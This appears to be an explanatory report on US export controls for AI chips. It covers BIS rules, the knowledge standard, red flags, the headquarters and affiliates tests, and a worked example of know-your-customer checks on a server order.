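# Know-your-customer checks on AI chip buyers, and whether a few large buyers make export controls easier to enforce

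## How AI chips reach their users, and which sales US law controls

AI chips are processors built for the enormous number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. American firms design most of the leading chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. The newest restriction is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the November 2026 rule. In it, BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use AI trained on such chips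 for purposes such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

A seller can follow such rules only if it knows whom it is dealing with. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a buyer is, who owns it, and where and for whom the goods will operate. This is difficult with AI chips because several companies handle them between the factory and the user, and the user may never handle them, since it can rent computing power over a network from another country. When controlled chips end up with a user or in a place that has no authorization for them, the industry calls it diversion.

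### From the designer to the tenant

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a current AI server rack from the American company Nvidia, holds 72 Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia designs the Rubin GPUs. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them on a 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

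A contract manufacturer has the chip's design files, can measure the silicon, and can estimate the number of transistors. It relies on the designer for the chip's exact performance, and it knows much less about where the chip will go. BIS therefore requires the manufacturer to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or finer is a controlled data center chip until it has evidence to the contrary, according to the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulations as of August 2026. A datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized is sufficient evidence. In some cases, so is a count showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the Rubin has 336 billion). An assurance from the end user alone is not sufficient. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote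 Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November 2026 rule narrows these ways of overcoming the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

The finished chips then go to server makers, many of them Taiwanese, which build the racks and ship them. Nvidia knows its direct customers by name. Besides server makers, they include distributors, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations), cloud providers and AI model makers, according to *Segment Information* in Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026. Nvidia has the best view of the market, but it knows less about who buys from its direct customers. In the same accounts, it estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from customers based in the United States and Europe. That is an accounting figure, and Nvidia may well know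 more about particular orders.

When a large cloud operator orders a rack of servers, the server maker normally knows which building it will go to. When a distributor orders it, the delivery address may be a warehouse. The distributor knows its own customer and what that customer has said about where the rack will be installed, which may be false. BIS guidance issued in May 2025 lists an unknown installation address as a red flag, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A red flag is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead with the sale.

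The next party in the chain is the data center owner, which may be a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud operators, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) or a neocloud (a smaller, newer company that mainly rents out AI chips). Some owners keep the chips for their own work, while others rent them to tenants, customers that use the chips over a network. The owner knows where the chips are and which account is using them. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that cloud companies already meter use for billing and could in principle cut a tenant off at once. They also cite reports of users linked to China who hid their identity behind intermediaries in countries with lax rules. A tenant's name on an invoice is therefore weak evidence of who benefits from the computing.

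The chain is often shorter than this. A cloud operator that buys directly from Nvidia and runs the chips in its own buildings replaces several of these companies, but its tenants are still separate users.

### Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers

US export controls apply to particular movements of goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If goods only pass through a country on the way, the shipment is treated as going to its final destination, so chips sent to China through Singapore count as an export to China. A delivery from Texas to a data center in Virginia is not an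 export, a re-export or an in-country transfer.

A rack built in Taiwan may never enter the United States, and it is not obvious why American law should reach it. It does so through a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. For AI chips the test has two parts:

- The item is on the list of controlled chips and computers, and it is either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or the output of a plant that is itself such a product (or has a major component that is).
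- The seller knows that the item is going to any location in the world.

The second part excludes almost nothing. The leading AI chips meet the first part because advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machinery, so these chips fall under the EAR wherever they are made.

Shipping the rack from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia is therefore a re-export. If the Malaysian owner later hands it to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer. A change in how the rack is used can also count as an in-country transfer, even if the rack stays where it is. So a data center owner can need an export license (government permission for a particular export, re-export or in-country transfer) even if it has never shipped anything abroad.

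### Measuring the chip

Most goods that fall under the EAR need no license. Whether a chip does depends in the first place on its power, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The official formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed listed on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. The formula includes it because a chip works faster on short numbers than on long ones, so counting operations alone would overstate the performance of chips that use short numbers.

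Two further rules matter in practice. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. And only "dense" speeds count, those a chip reaches without skipping over zeros in the data. Nvidia's specification pages for the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and for the current Nvidia Rubin give the following:

| Chip | Bit length | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
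| A100 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| A100 | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| Rubin | 16 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Rubin | 8 | 17,500 | 140,000 |
| Rubin | 4 | 35,000 | 140,000 |

The A100 thus has a TPP of 4,992, and the Rubin has one of 140,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for the Rubin at 4 bits, but marks that speed as sparse, so it does not count toward TPP.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The A100 exceeds it by 4%, and the Rubin's TPP is 29 times the threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if it has a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimeter of advanced silicon, which makes it harder for designers to escape the control by dividing the same computing power among smaller chips. TPP adds up across chips, so the 72 GPUs in the rack have a combined TPP of 10,080,000.

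### Destination, headquarters and use

Once the item has been classified, the need for a license can depend on the destination country, the location of the buyer's headquarters, or how the item will be used. The rules are strictest for the D:5 countries, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The headquarters test extends to the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

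The November 2026 rule can treat the same rack quite differently from one case to another. The examples assume that no military use is intended and that no party is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements.

| Where the rack goes | License? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| A German company's data center in Germany, with German tenants | No | Nothing triggers a requirement |
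| A Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia | Yes | Destination |
| An American hyperscaler's data center in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the sale | Headquarters |
| The German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
| A German company's data center in Germany that rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company | Yes | Use |

Malaysia appears here because BIS regards it as a country with a raised risk of diversion, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The three German cases are harder for a seller because the shipping papers may show the same goods, the same country and perhaps the same city. Two of these sales need a license and one doesn't, depending only on who owns the buyer and who its tenants are. The seller has to get this information from the buyer or from its own research.

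Liability also depends on the type of control. According to Morgan Lewis, a seller can breach controls based on the item without knowing it, but many controls on end use and end user depend on the seller's knowledge. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores warning signs may count as knowing.

### How the rules developed

The controls have grown in steps, and not always in one direction.

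- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security places new controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them, and restricts items intended for supercomputers in China.
- October 2023: BIS expands the controls and redraws the description of the covered chips, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with easier terms for certain companies and allied countries. BIS never enforces it.
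- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and issues a list of red flags and recommended checks for sales of advanced AI chips.
- January 2026: BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip of an older generation, and comparable chips, with conditions that Tang and Tran consider hard to enforce once the chips are in China.
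- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds the five countries with a raised risk of diversion, and requires a license for chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

The first two steps dealt mainly with the chip and the country. Since 2025, BIS has focused more on the customer, and lately on the customer's customers, which leaves much of the checking to private companies. The amount of work should depend partly on the market. A seller with a handful of enormous customers can study each one closely, and BIS can watch the same handful. This is harder when there are hundreds of small customers, some founded last year and some reached only through distributors. But a hyperscaler may have many tenants of its own, and a smuggler needs only a small part of the world's supply, so it is not obvious that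 the number of buyers matters for enforcement.

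## What the law expects a chip seller to know

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain no general identity-checking requirement like the one for US banks, and they do not oblige every exporter to collect shareholder lists or company registration papers before a sale. Chip sellers check their customers mainly because they are liable if a sale breaks the rules, in some cases even if the buyer deceived them completely.

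The November 2026 rule comes closer to an outright duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes in the rule that chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries, such as China. But BIS presents this due diligence as part of complying with one new control, on data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from those places. Morrison Foerster explains that this control applies only when the seller has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction.

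### Knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" in section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller knows of a circumstance if it is aware of a high probability that the circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning more.

Suppose a distributor orders forty racks for a data center in Germany, but the address is an empty field. A seller who had no sign of this lacked knowledge. If one of the seller's engineers had seen the field and reported it, the seller was probably aware of a high probability that the racks were going somewhere else. If a manager had canceled the engineer's visit for fear of what the engineer might find, the cancellation is evidence of willful avoidance.

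American anti-bribery law uses the same "high probability" standard. It has been part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988 and of the EAR since 1996, according to NYU's corporate compliance blog, Compliance & Enforcement. In bribery cases, the government mainly uses it against companies whose agents pay bribes for them. The parallel with chip distributors is fairly close, since in both cases an intermediary breaks the law and the company behind it may prefer not to know.

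Carelessness is a harder case. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge, but the definition in force in August 2026 has no such test. A seller that missed a clue through incompetence can therefore argue that it was unaware of any problem. That argument is risky, because the definition also lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge.

### Red flags as evidence

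BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, allows a firm to rely on what a customer has told it if nothing abnormal appears in the information that reaches the firm. In that case, the firm has no duty to verify the customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it.

A firm that sees a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination, and then re-examine all the information. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't and the firm sells anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of any violation that follows. A firm that still has doubts should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a license application.

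BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, so failing to follow it is not in itself a violation. But a red flag can still be used as evidence, because a seller that saw one and did nothing cannot easily say it was unaware of the risk.

Most red flags on the general list can arise with any kind of export. Examples include a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, and a customer declining routine installation. Red Flag 21 demands more of chip sellers. It covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as one from a distributor that would never use the equipment itself. BIS says the flag matters especially for goods whose suppliers would typically have this information, such as advanced computing items. An AI chip seller that does not know the final user therefore already has a red flag to resolve.

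Sellers also may not protect themselves by deliberately avoiding information, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where a product is going. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

What an employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, which creates a difficulty for large sellers. A salesperson in Singapore may know that the buyer is a new company, a credit officer may know that it offered to pay cash, and an engineer may know that it declined installation. Perhaps none of them finds the order alarming, but the company can still be answerable for what all three know. BIS therefore advises firms to make sure such information reaches responsible senior officials, and warns that failing to do so could itself count as self-blinding.

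### Knowledge after the sale, and knowledge of military use

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids dealing with an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. It applies not only to the original seller but also to many others who deal with the item. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it bars banks from financing or otherwise servicing such items, under the same knowledge standard.

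For a server maker, the prohibition matters most after delivery. Suppose it lawfully ships racks to a German company in January and learns in March that the buyer has sent them to China without a license. Repairing the racks in April would violate the prohibition, even though the original shipment was lawful. Red Flag 22 in the BIS guidance covers requests to service or upgrade equipment whose license history is in doubt, so support staff need some of the same information as sales staff.

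The catch-all controls also depend on knowledge. They can require a license for a sale that would not otherwise need one, if the seller knows that the goods will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the May 2025 guidance, applies these controls to the training of AI models. A license requirement can arise when a seller knows both of the following:

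- A cloud provider will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

The controls can also apply to a data center owner that changes how it uses chips it already has, and to Americans who provide support for the training.

Of the two, the model's purpose is much harder to establish. A general-purpose model can both draft emails and analyze satellite images, and its developer has little reason to tell a chip supplier about the second use. The November 2026 rule removes this difficulty for large amounts of computing power, because its control applies whether or not anyone knows of a military purpose. The catch-all controls still matter for smaller amounts. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company has broken no rule.

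### The headquarters test and the argument over a gap

A Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement by ordering chips through a subsidiary in another country, because the headquarters test extends to the buyer's ultimate parent. BIS introduced the test on November 17, 2023. At first it applied only when the seller had knowledge of where the headquarters was, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the EAR. That section imposes strict liability, according to Hogan Lovells, so a seller can breach it without knowing who the parent is, even if the buyer lied.

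Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear to sellers whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The test was older than the rule, but for those chips it now stood in a provision that the rule had rewritten. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, says it was uncertain what applied during this period.

BIS published its answer, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, on May 31, 2026. BIS wrote that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise of non-enforcement did not cover it. BIS added that, until further notice, genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the clarification. Hogan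 Lovells takes this to mean that their continued use would not breach General Prohibition 10.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of the administration argued during the week after the clarification about whether the year before it had left a gap in the controls. They also argued about whether companies had used the gap to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licenses. An anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened," had circulated in Washington two days before the clarification. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but BIS's non-enforcement announcement came less than 13 months before the clarification, so that figure is too high.

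BIS seems to have the stronger legal argument. The requirement never left the regulations, and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. But a seller reading the announcement in 2025 could reasonably have thought otherwise, and BIS would have had little need to reassure data centers if it had been sure that no such chips were in use. The uncertainty mattered most in places like Malaysia and Singapore, where there was no license requirement based on destination before 2025, so the headquarters test was the main obstacle for a Chinese subsidiary. Since November 2026, both countries have also had a destination requirement. The headquarters test is still the main restriction on Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Germany.

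In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes the headquarters test as an existing requirement. If sellers remain strictly liable for violating it, being allowed to rely on a customer's statements gives them limited protection. A seller whose customer gave a false answer about its parent company may face a smaller penalty, but the sale was still unlicensed.

### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test depends on the country of the ultimate parent, while the Affiliates Rule depends on whether an owner, in any country, is already on a US restricted list.

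The Entity List traditionally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name that was not automatically subject to the restrictions. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or, in certain cases, the Treasury's sanctions list (BIS, 2025). BIS took the 50% threshold from long-standing Treasury practice.

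The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. It took effect on September 29, 2025, and BIS suspended it for one year from November 10. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025), the suspension followed trade talks in which China put off its own restrictions on rare earths and magnets. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through January 10, 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again.

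Kharon, a company that sells data on ownership and sanctions, gives an example of how the percentages work. Companies A and B, both on the Entity List, own 35% and 15% of company C, which owns 50% of company D. Neither C nor D is on any list.

- Listed owners' share of C: 35% + 15% = 50%, so the rule covers C.
- C's share of D: 50%, so the rule covers D as well.
- A and B's combined economic interest in D: 50% × 50% = 25%.

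The last figure doesn't affect the result, because the calculation starts over at each level and C counts as fully restricted once its listed share reaches the threshold. If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, that share would fall to 49%, and neither C nor D would be automatically restricted. BIS would still treat the remaining stake as a red flag.

If A and B are Chinese, C is Dutch and D runs a data center in Germany, the headquarters test may well miss D, because a 35% shareholder one level up is not obviously its ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule would cover D, but while that rule is suspended, a seller could perhaps supply D without a license, as long as D was not acting for A or B. Kharon cites BIS's view that a sale through an agent, front or shell company for a listed party would probably be a violation even during the suspension. BIS also encourages extra checks whenever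 a seller knows a buyer is an affiliate of a listed company.

Red Flag 29, which is part of the Affiliates Rule and is suspended with it, requires more of sellers than the other red flags do. A seller that knows a buyer has a listed owner must find out what percentage that owner holds. If it cannot, it must obtain any license that the owner's listing would require, unless an exception applies, so missing ownership data can be enough to stop a sale. BIS has also warned exporters that they are strictly liable under the Affiliates Rule (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule*, 2025).

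The ownership percentage may be hard to find. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, reports that no commercial screening tool yet adds up ownership across the lists. It also warns that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid a company from obtaining the data. The alternative is to apply for a license, but Parker Poe reports that BIS has its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years.

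### How bank checks differ

The phrase "know your customer" is better known from banking, where it refers to standing duties that a bank must carry out even when a customer looks ordinary. *Part 1010* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the general federal rules against money laundering, has separate sections on customer identification, the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and reports to the government.

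Two summaries on the regulatory news site RegAlert describe the main standards. A bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer. For corporate customers, it must also identify and verify the beneficial owners, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering. FinCEN defines beneficial owners as individuals who hold at least 25% of the equity or have significant responsibility for controlling the company.

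| | Bank | AI chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Must verify every customer | Has no general duty to verify until a red flag appears |
| Owners | Must identify individuals with 25% or more, or with significant control | Needs the ultimate parent's headquarters, but has no general duty to identify individuals |
| Monitoring | Must understand the relationship and watch for suspicious transactions | Has no general duty to watch the chips after delivery, but may not service them knowing of a violation |
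| Suspicious activity | Must report it to FinCEN | May decline the sale and tell nobody |

Chip sellers, unlike banks, have no duty to report suspicious customers, and this is probably the most serious difference for enforcement. A chip seller that turns away a suspicious buyer has done what BIS asks. The buyer can then try another distributor, which knows nothing of the first refusal, and BIS may never hear of either approach. When a bank files a report, investigators can connect it with reports from other banks.

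Banks help enforce export controls. BIS advises them to screen their customers and, where appropriate, their customers' customers against trade data on companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. Abdelhady, a lawyer who analyzed BIS's guidance to banks, notes that in 2023 FinCEN and BIS introduced a key term for banks to use in reports about export control evasion. A chip smuggler's bank may therefore be the first to report it.

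Copying the bank rules would solve only part of the problem, though. Bank checks can verify who owns a company, but they rarely show where its servers are or how they are used. Chip sellers need that information too, because a buyer that passes an identity check can still resell its servers the day after they arrive.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, provides for criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the violation was willful. Civil penalties don't require this because civil liability is strict. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation ($374,474 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is usually the larger amount. On a $3 million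 sale, the maximum would be $6 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could hurt a chip seller more than a fine.

A company that discovers its own violation can generally choose whether to report it, using the voluntary self-disclosure procedure in Section 764.5 of the EAR. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, disclosure generally halves the starting figure for the penalty, while deliberately concealing a significant violation counts against the company. A company that discloses can also ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with goods that General Prohibition 10 would otherwise bar it from handling. Parker Poe advises companies to document their ownership checks as they make them, because in an enforcement case that record can matter as much as the outcome of the sale.

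BIS ended its clarification of May 31, 2026 by referring to the disclosure procedure. A distributor that had sold servers to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in the previous year then had to choose between admitting to an unlicensed sale, with BIS's own announcement of May 2025 as its main excuse, and keeping quiet in the hope that nobody else would report it.

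## What a check on a chip buyer involves, step by step

BIS's May 2025 guidance is the closest thing to instructions for checking the buyer of AI chips. It lists eleven red flags, seven recommended checks and what to ask for in a customer's certificate. BIS recommends the checks for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power, especially if they are outside a group of mostly allied countries. The checks are no more binding than BIS's general guidance, but BIS could treat skipping them as willful avoidance of the facts, according to *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman.

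### The eleven red flags

The red flags cover five things about a buyer. BIS combines an unknown installation address and an unknown parent company in one red flag, but the table lists them separately.

| What the seller is testing | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| History | The buyer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022; it received some before then and far more since; it has little presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from versions in other languages |
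| Ownership | The seller cannot find out where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the buyer will not say |
| Delivery address | The installation address is unknown; it is a home, and the order is too large for personal use; the recipient is a freight forwarder or similar firm with no use for the chips; a party on a US restricted list has the same or a similar address; the end user's address is a virtual office, a law office or a shipping company; the purchaser is in a country that already requires a license |
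| Capacity | The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers |
| The buyer's own customers | A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China |

Exporters of other goods would recognize many of these. According to *Trade Compliance Flash*, an alert from another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, the guidance echoes earlier BIS advice on the diversion of simpler chips to Russia and Iran. But the comparison with purchases before October 2022 and the question about infrastructure are specific to AI chips.

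The October 2022 comparison flags too many companies to be very useful by itself. It raises a red flag for any buyer that made no purchases before then or has greatly increased its purchases since. After four years of rapid growth in AI, that probably includes almost every serious customer, even the hyperscalers.

The address is more informative, and a seller can easily check it with maps, photographs and a phone call to the landlord. This check can mislead, though, because honest start-ups sometimes use virtual offices and smugglers can rent real ones. Power capacity is harder to fake because a large connection involves a utility and usually a landlord, both of which keep records that the buyer does not control.

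None of the eleven red flags concerns who pays, which seems a serious omission. In August 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, for exporting AI chips to China. The company allegedly received about $1 million from a firm in China that was not among the listed end users, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

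### What the recommended checks can establish

The incorporation date is the easiest check. It appears in a company register or on the business license, and BIS suggests looking for dates after October 2022. ALX's founders, for example, set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in the case. But many neoclouds are just as new, and a smuggler can buy an old company. The date is more useful when the seller also looks at the buyer's line of business. Prosecutors describe Janford Realtor, a Florida company, as a front for exporting chips to China. Morrison Foerster reports that it had no legitimate role in the chip industry, which a seller could have suspected from its name.

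The end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the chips, where and for what. BIS suggests that it cover:

- the buyer's role in the sale, and the name and address of the end user if that is someone else
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the headquarters of the buyer, the end user and their ultimate parents
- what the buyer will do with the chips: use them, stock them, resell them (and to whom) or rent them out
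- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to later buyers

A cloud provider should also attest that it does not let companies from D:5 countries or Macau use the chips to train AI models.

A dishonest buyer will sign all of this, and Morgan Lewis warns that standard clauses and self-certifications cannot by themselves outweigh other signs of a violation. Customers in China may have trouble signing even if they are honest, because they may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The certificate is useful mainly because it commits the buyer to details that the seller can check. BIS gives the example of a phone number that does not match the country where the customer is supposed to be.

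In the data center attestation, the building's owner confirms that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. A lease and the utility's connection agreement would be good supporting evidence. A truthful owner can still mislead the seller, for instance by quoting power that the utility has promised but not yet connected, or by counting the same power for two tenants. The owner also may not know what the tenant will do with the servers after a month.

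BIS therefore calls it a best practice to visit the site or send an independent, certified auditor. A visitor or auditor can see whether the transformers and cooling equipment exist, but there are no servers to count before the sale, so the visit shows only that the buyer could install them there. The guidance does not specify who should certify auditors or what they should examine. Confirming that the servers are still there a year later requires checks after delivery, such as visits by US officials.

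Last, BIS asks sellers to find out whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because a site that large could train AI models for companies in D:5 countries or Macau. A buyer with a lot of power can therefore face extra scrutiny, although having too little power for its order can also raise suspicion. The guidance does not specify whether the 10 megawatts include cooling.

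### An order for 2,000 servers

Suppose a cloud company founded in Malaysia in December 2025 orders 2,000 eight-chip servers a year later, all for a rented data center near Kuala Lumpur. The buyer is invented, and the figures per server and per chip are assumptions, roughly in line with Nvidia's H200.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Chips | 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 |
| Price | 2,000 × $300,000 | $600 million |
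| Power for the servers | 2,000 × 10 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| Power including cooling and losses | 20 megawatts × 1.3 | 26 megawatts |
| Combined TPP | 16,000 chips × 16,000 | 256 million |

The buyer's brochure describes a 40-megawatt site. In the attestation, the landlord writes that the utility supplies 12 megawatts today and has promised the rest for 2028. With cooling, each server needs 13 kilowatts, so 12 megawatts can run 923 of them. The site could not power the other 1,077 servers, which hold 8,616 chips. The buyer may be ordering early because it expects a long wait. But servers in storage are easy to resell without anyone noticing a loss of computing power.

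A site can fall above or below the 10-megawatt threshold depending on whether cooling is counted. The 923 servers draw 9.2 megawatts by themselves and 12 megawatts with cooling. A cautious seller would use the higher figure.

The seller then checks who owns the buyer. The Malaysian register shows that the founder holds 40% of the company and a Singapore holding company holds 60%. The Singapore register shows that a British Virgin Islands company owns 70% of the holding company and a local investor owns the rest. The British Virgin Islands company's economic interest in the buyer is only 42% (60% × 70%), but it controls the holding company, which controls the buyer. The ultimate parent is therefore either this company or someone above it. The British Virgin Islands company's shareholders are not public, so the seller has not established where the ultimate parent is headquartered, which is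 itself a red flag.

The seller also checks who is funding the order. The company has $2 million in capital and has placed a $600 million order, so somebody else must be paying. It could be a bank, an investor or a future tenant that has paid in advance. The seller may learn more about who is behind the order from that party's name than from the share registers.

The buyer has also signed a statement that none of its users are headquartered in China. But its Chinese-language website, unlike the English one, advertises computing power for training models overseas and lists a sales office in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold in the November 2026 rule at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which this buyer would exceed by renting just 94 of its 2,000 servers to Chinese companies. Those servers draw less than 1 megawatt, so the 10-megawatt threshold in the older guidance is now a poor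 guide to which data centers deserve attention.

The seller cannot ship yet in any case, because the November 2026 rule requires a license for Malaysia. It can apply for one, ask more questions first, or refuse. Asking is the sensible choice here, since every one of these facts could have an innocent explanation. The seller should request:

- the shareholder register of the British Virgin Islands company, certified by someone independent of the buyer
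- the source of the $600 million
- a letter from the utility, sent directly to the seller, with the dates on which more power will be available
- the main tenants, with their ultimate parents, and an explanation of the Chinese website

If the buyer will not name its owner or its financier, the seller should refuse the sale. In practice, it should also refuse if the ultimate parent is Chinese, because BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial. If the answers are good, the seller could visit the site and apply for a license for 923 servers, leaving the rest until the power is connected. It could also write audit rights and grounds for termination into the contract, as Morrison Foerster advises.

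### The same order from a hyperscaler

Now suppose that an American hyperscaler orders the same 2,000 servers for its own data center in Malaysia.

| Step | One-year-old cloud company | American hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| License for Malaysia | Needed | Not needed if the seller reports the sale |
| History | One year, with no earlier purchases | Many years of orders, though the sharp rise since 2022 is formally a red flag |
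| Ownership | Registers in three places, one of them closed | Public filings in the United States |
| Source of the money | Unknown | Published accounts |
| Power | Enough for 923 servers | The same 26 megawatts, with a record of running similar sites |
| Tenants | Few, with a doubtful attestation | Very many |

Most of the steps now take an afternoon, and the seller can reuse much of the work for the next order, but checking tenants takes as much work as before. A hyperscaler with Chinese cloud customers cannot truthfully state that it has none, and the seller cannot practically examine thousands of accounts, so it has to rely on the hyperscaler's own screening. The exemption for American companies does not remove this problem, because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to the license requirement for countries such as Malaysia, not to the control on rented computing power.

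The difference in paperwork may also affect who buys the chips. The exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand over other data center operators, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

### Checks as license conditions

In an ordinary sale, the seller decides which evidence is good enough, and BIS may never see it. Since January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required the evidence in advance for certain sales to China. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter that supplies the required certifications gets a case-by-case review. Otherwise, the presumption of denial remains.

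The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no party on the Entity List is involved or will have remote access. It must also list any intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents the chips out, it may not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

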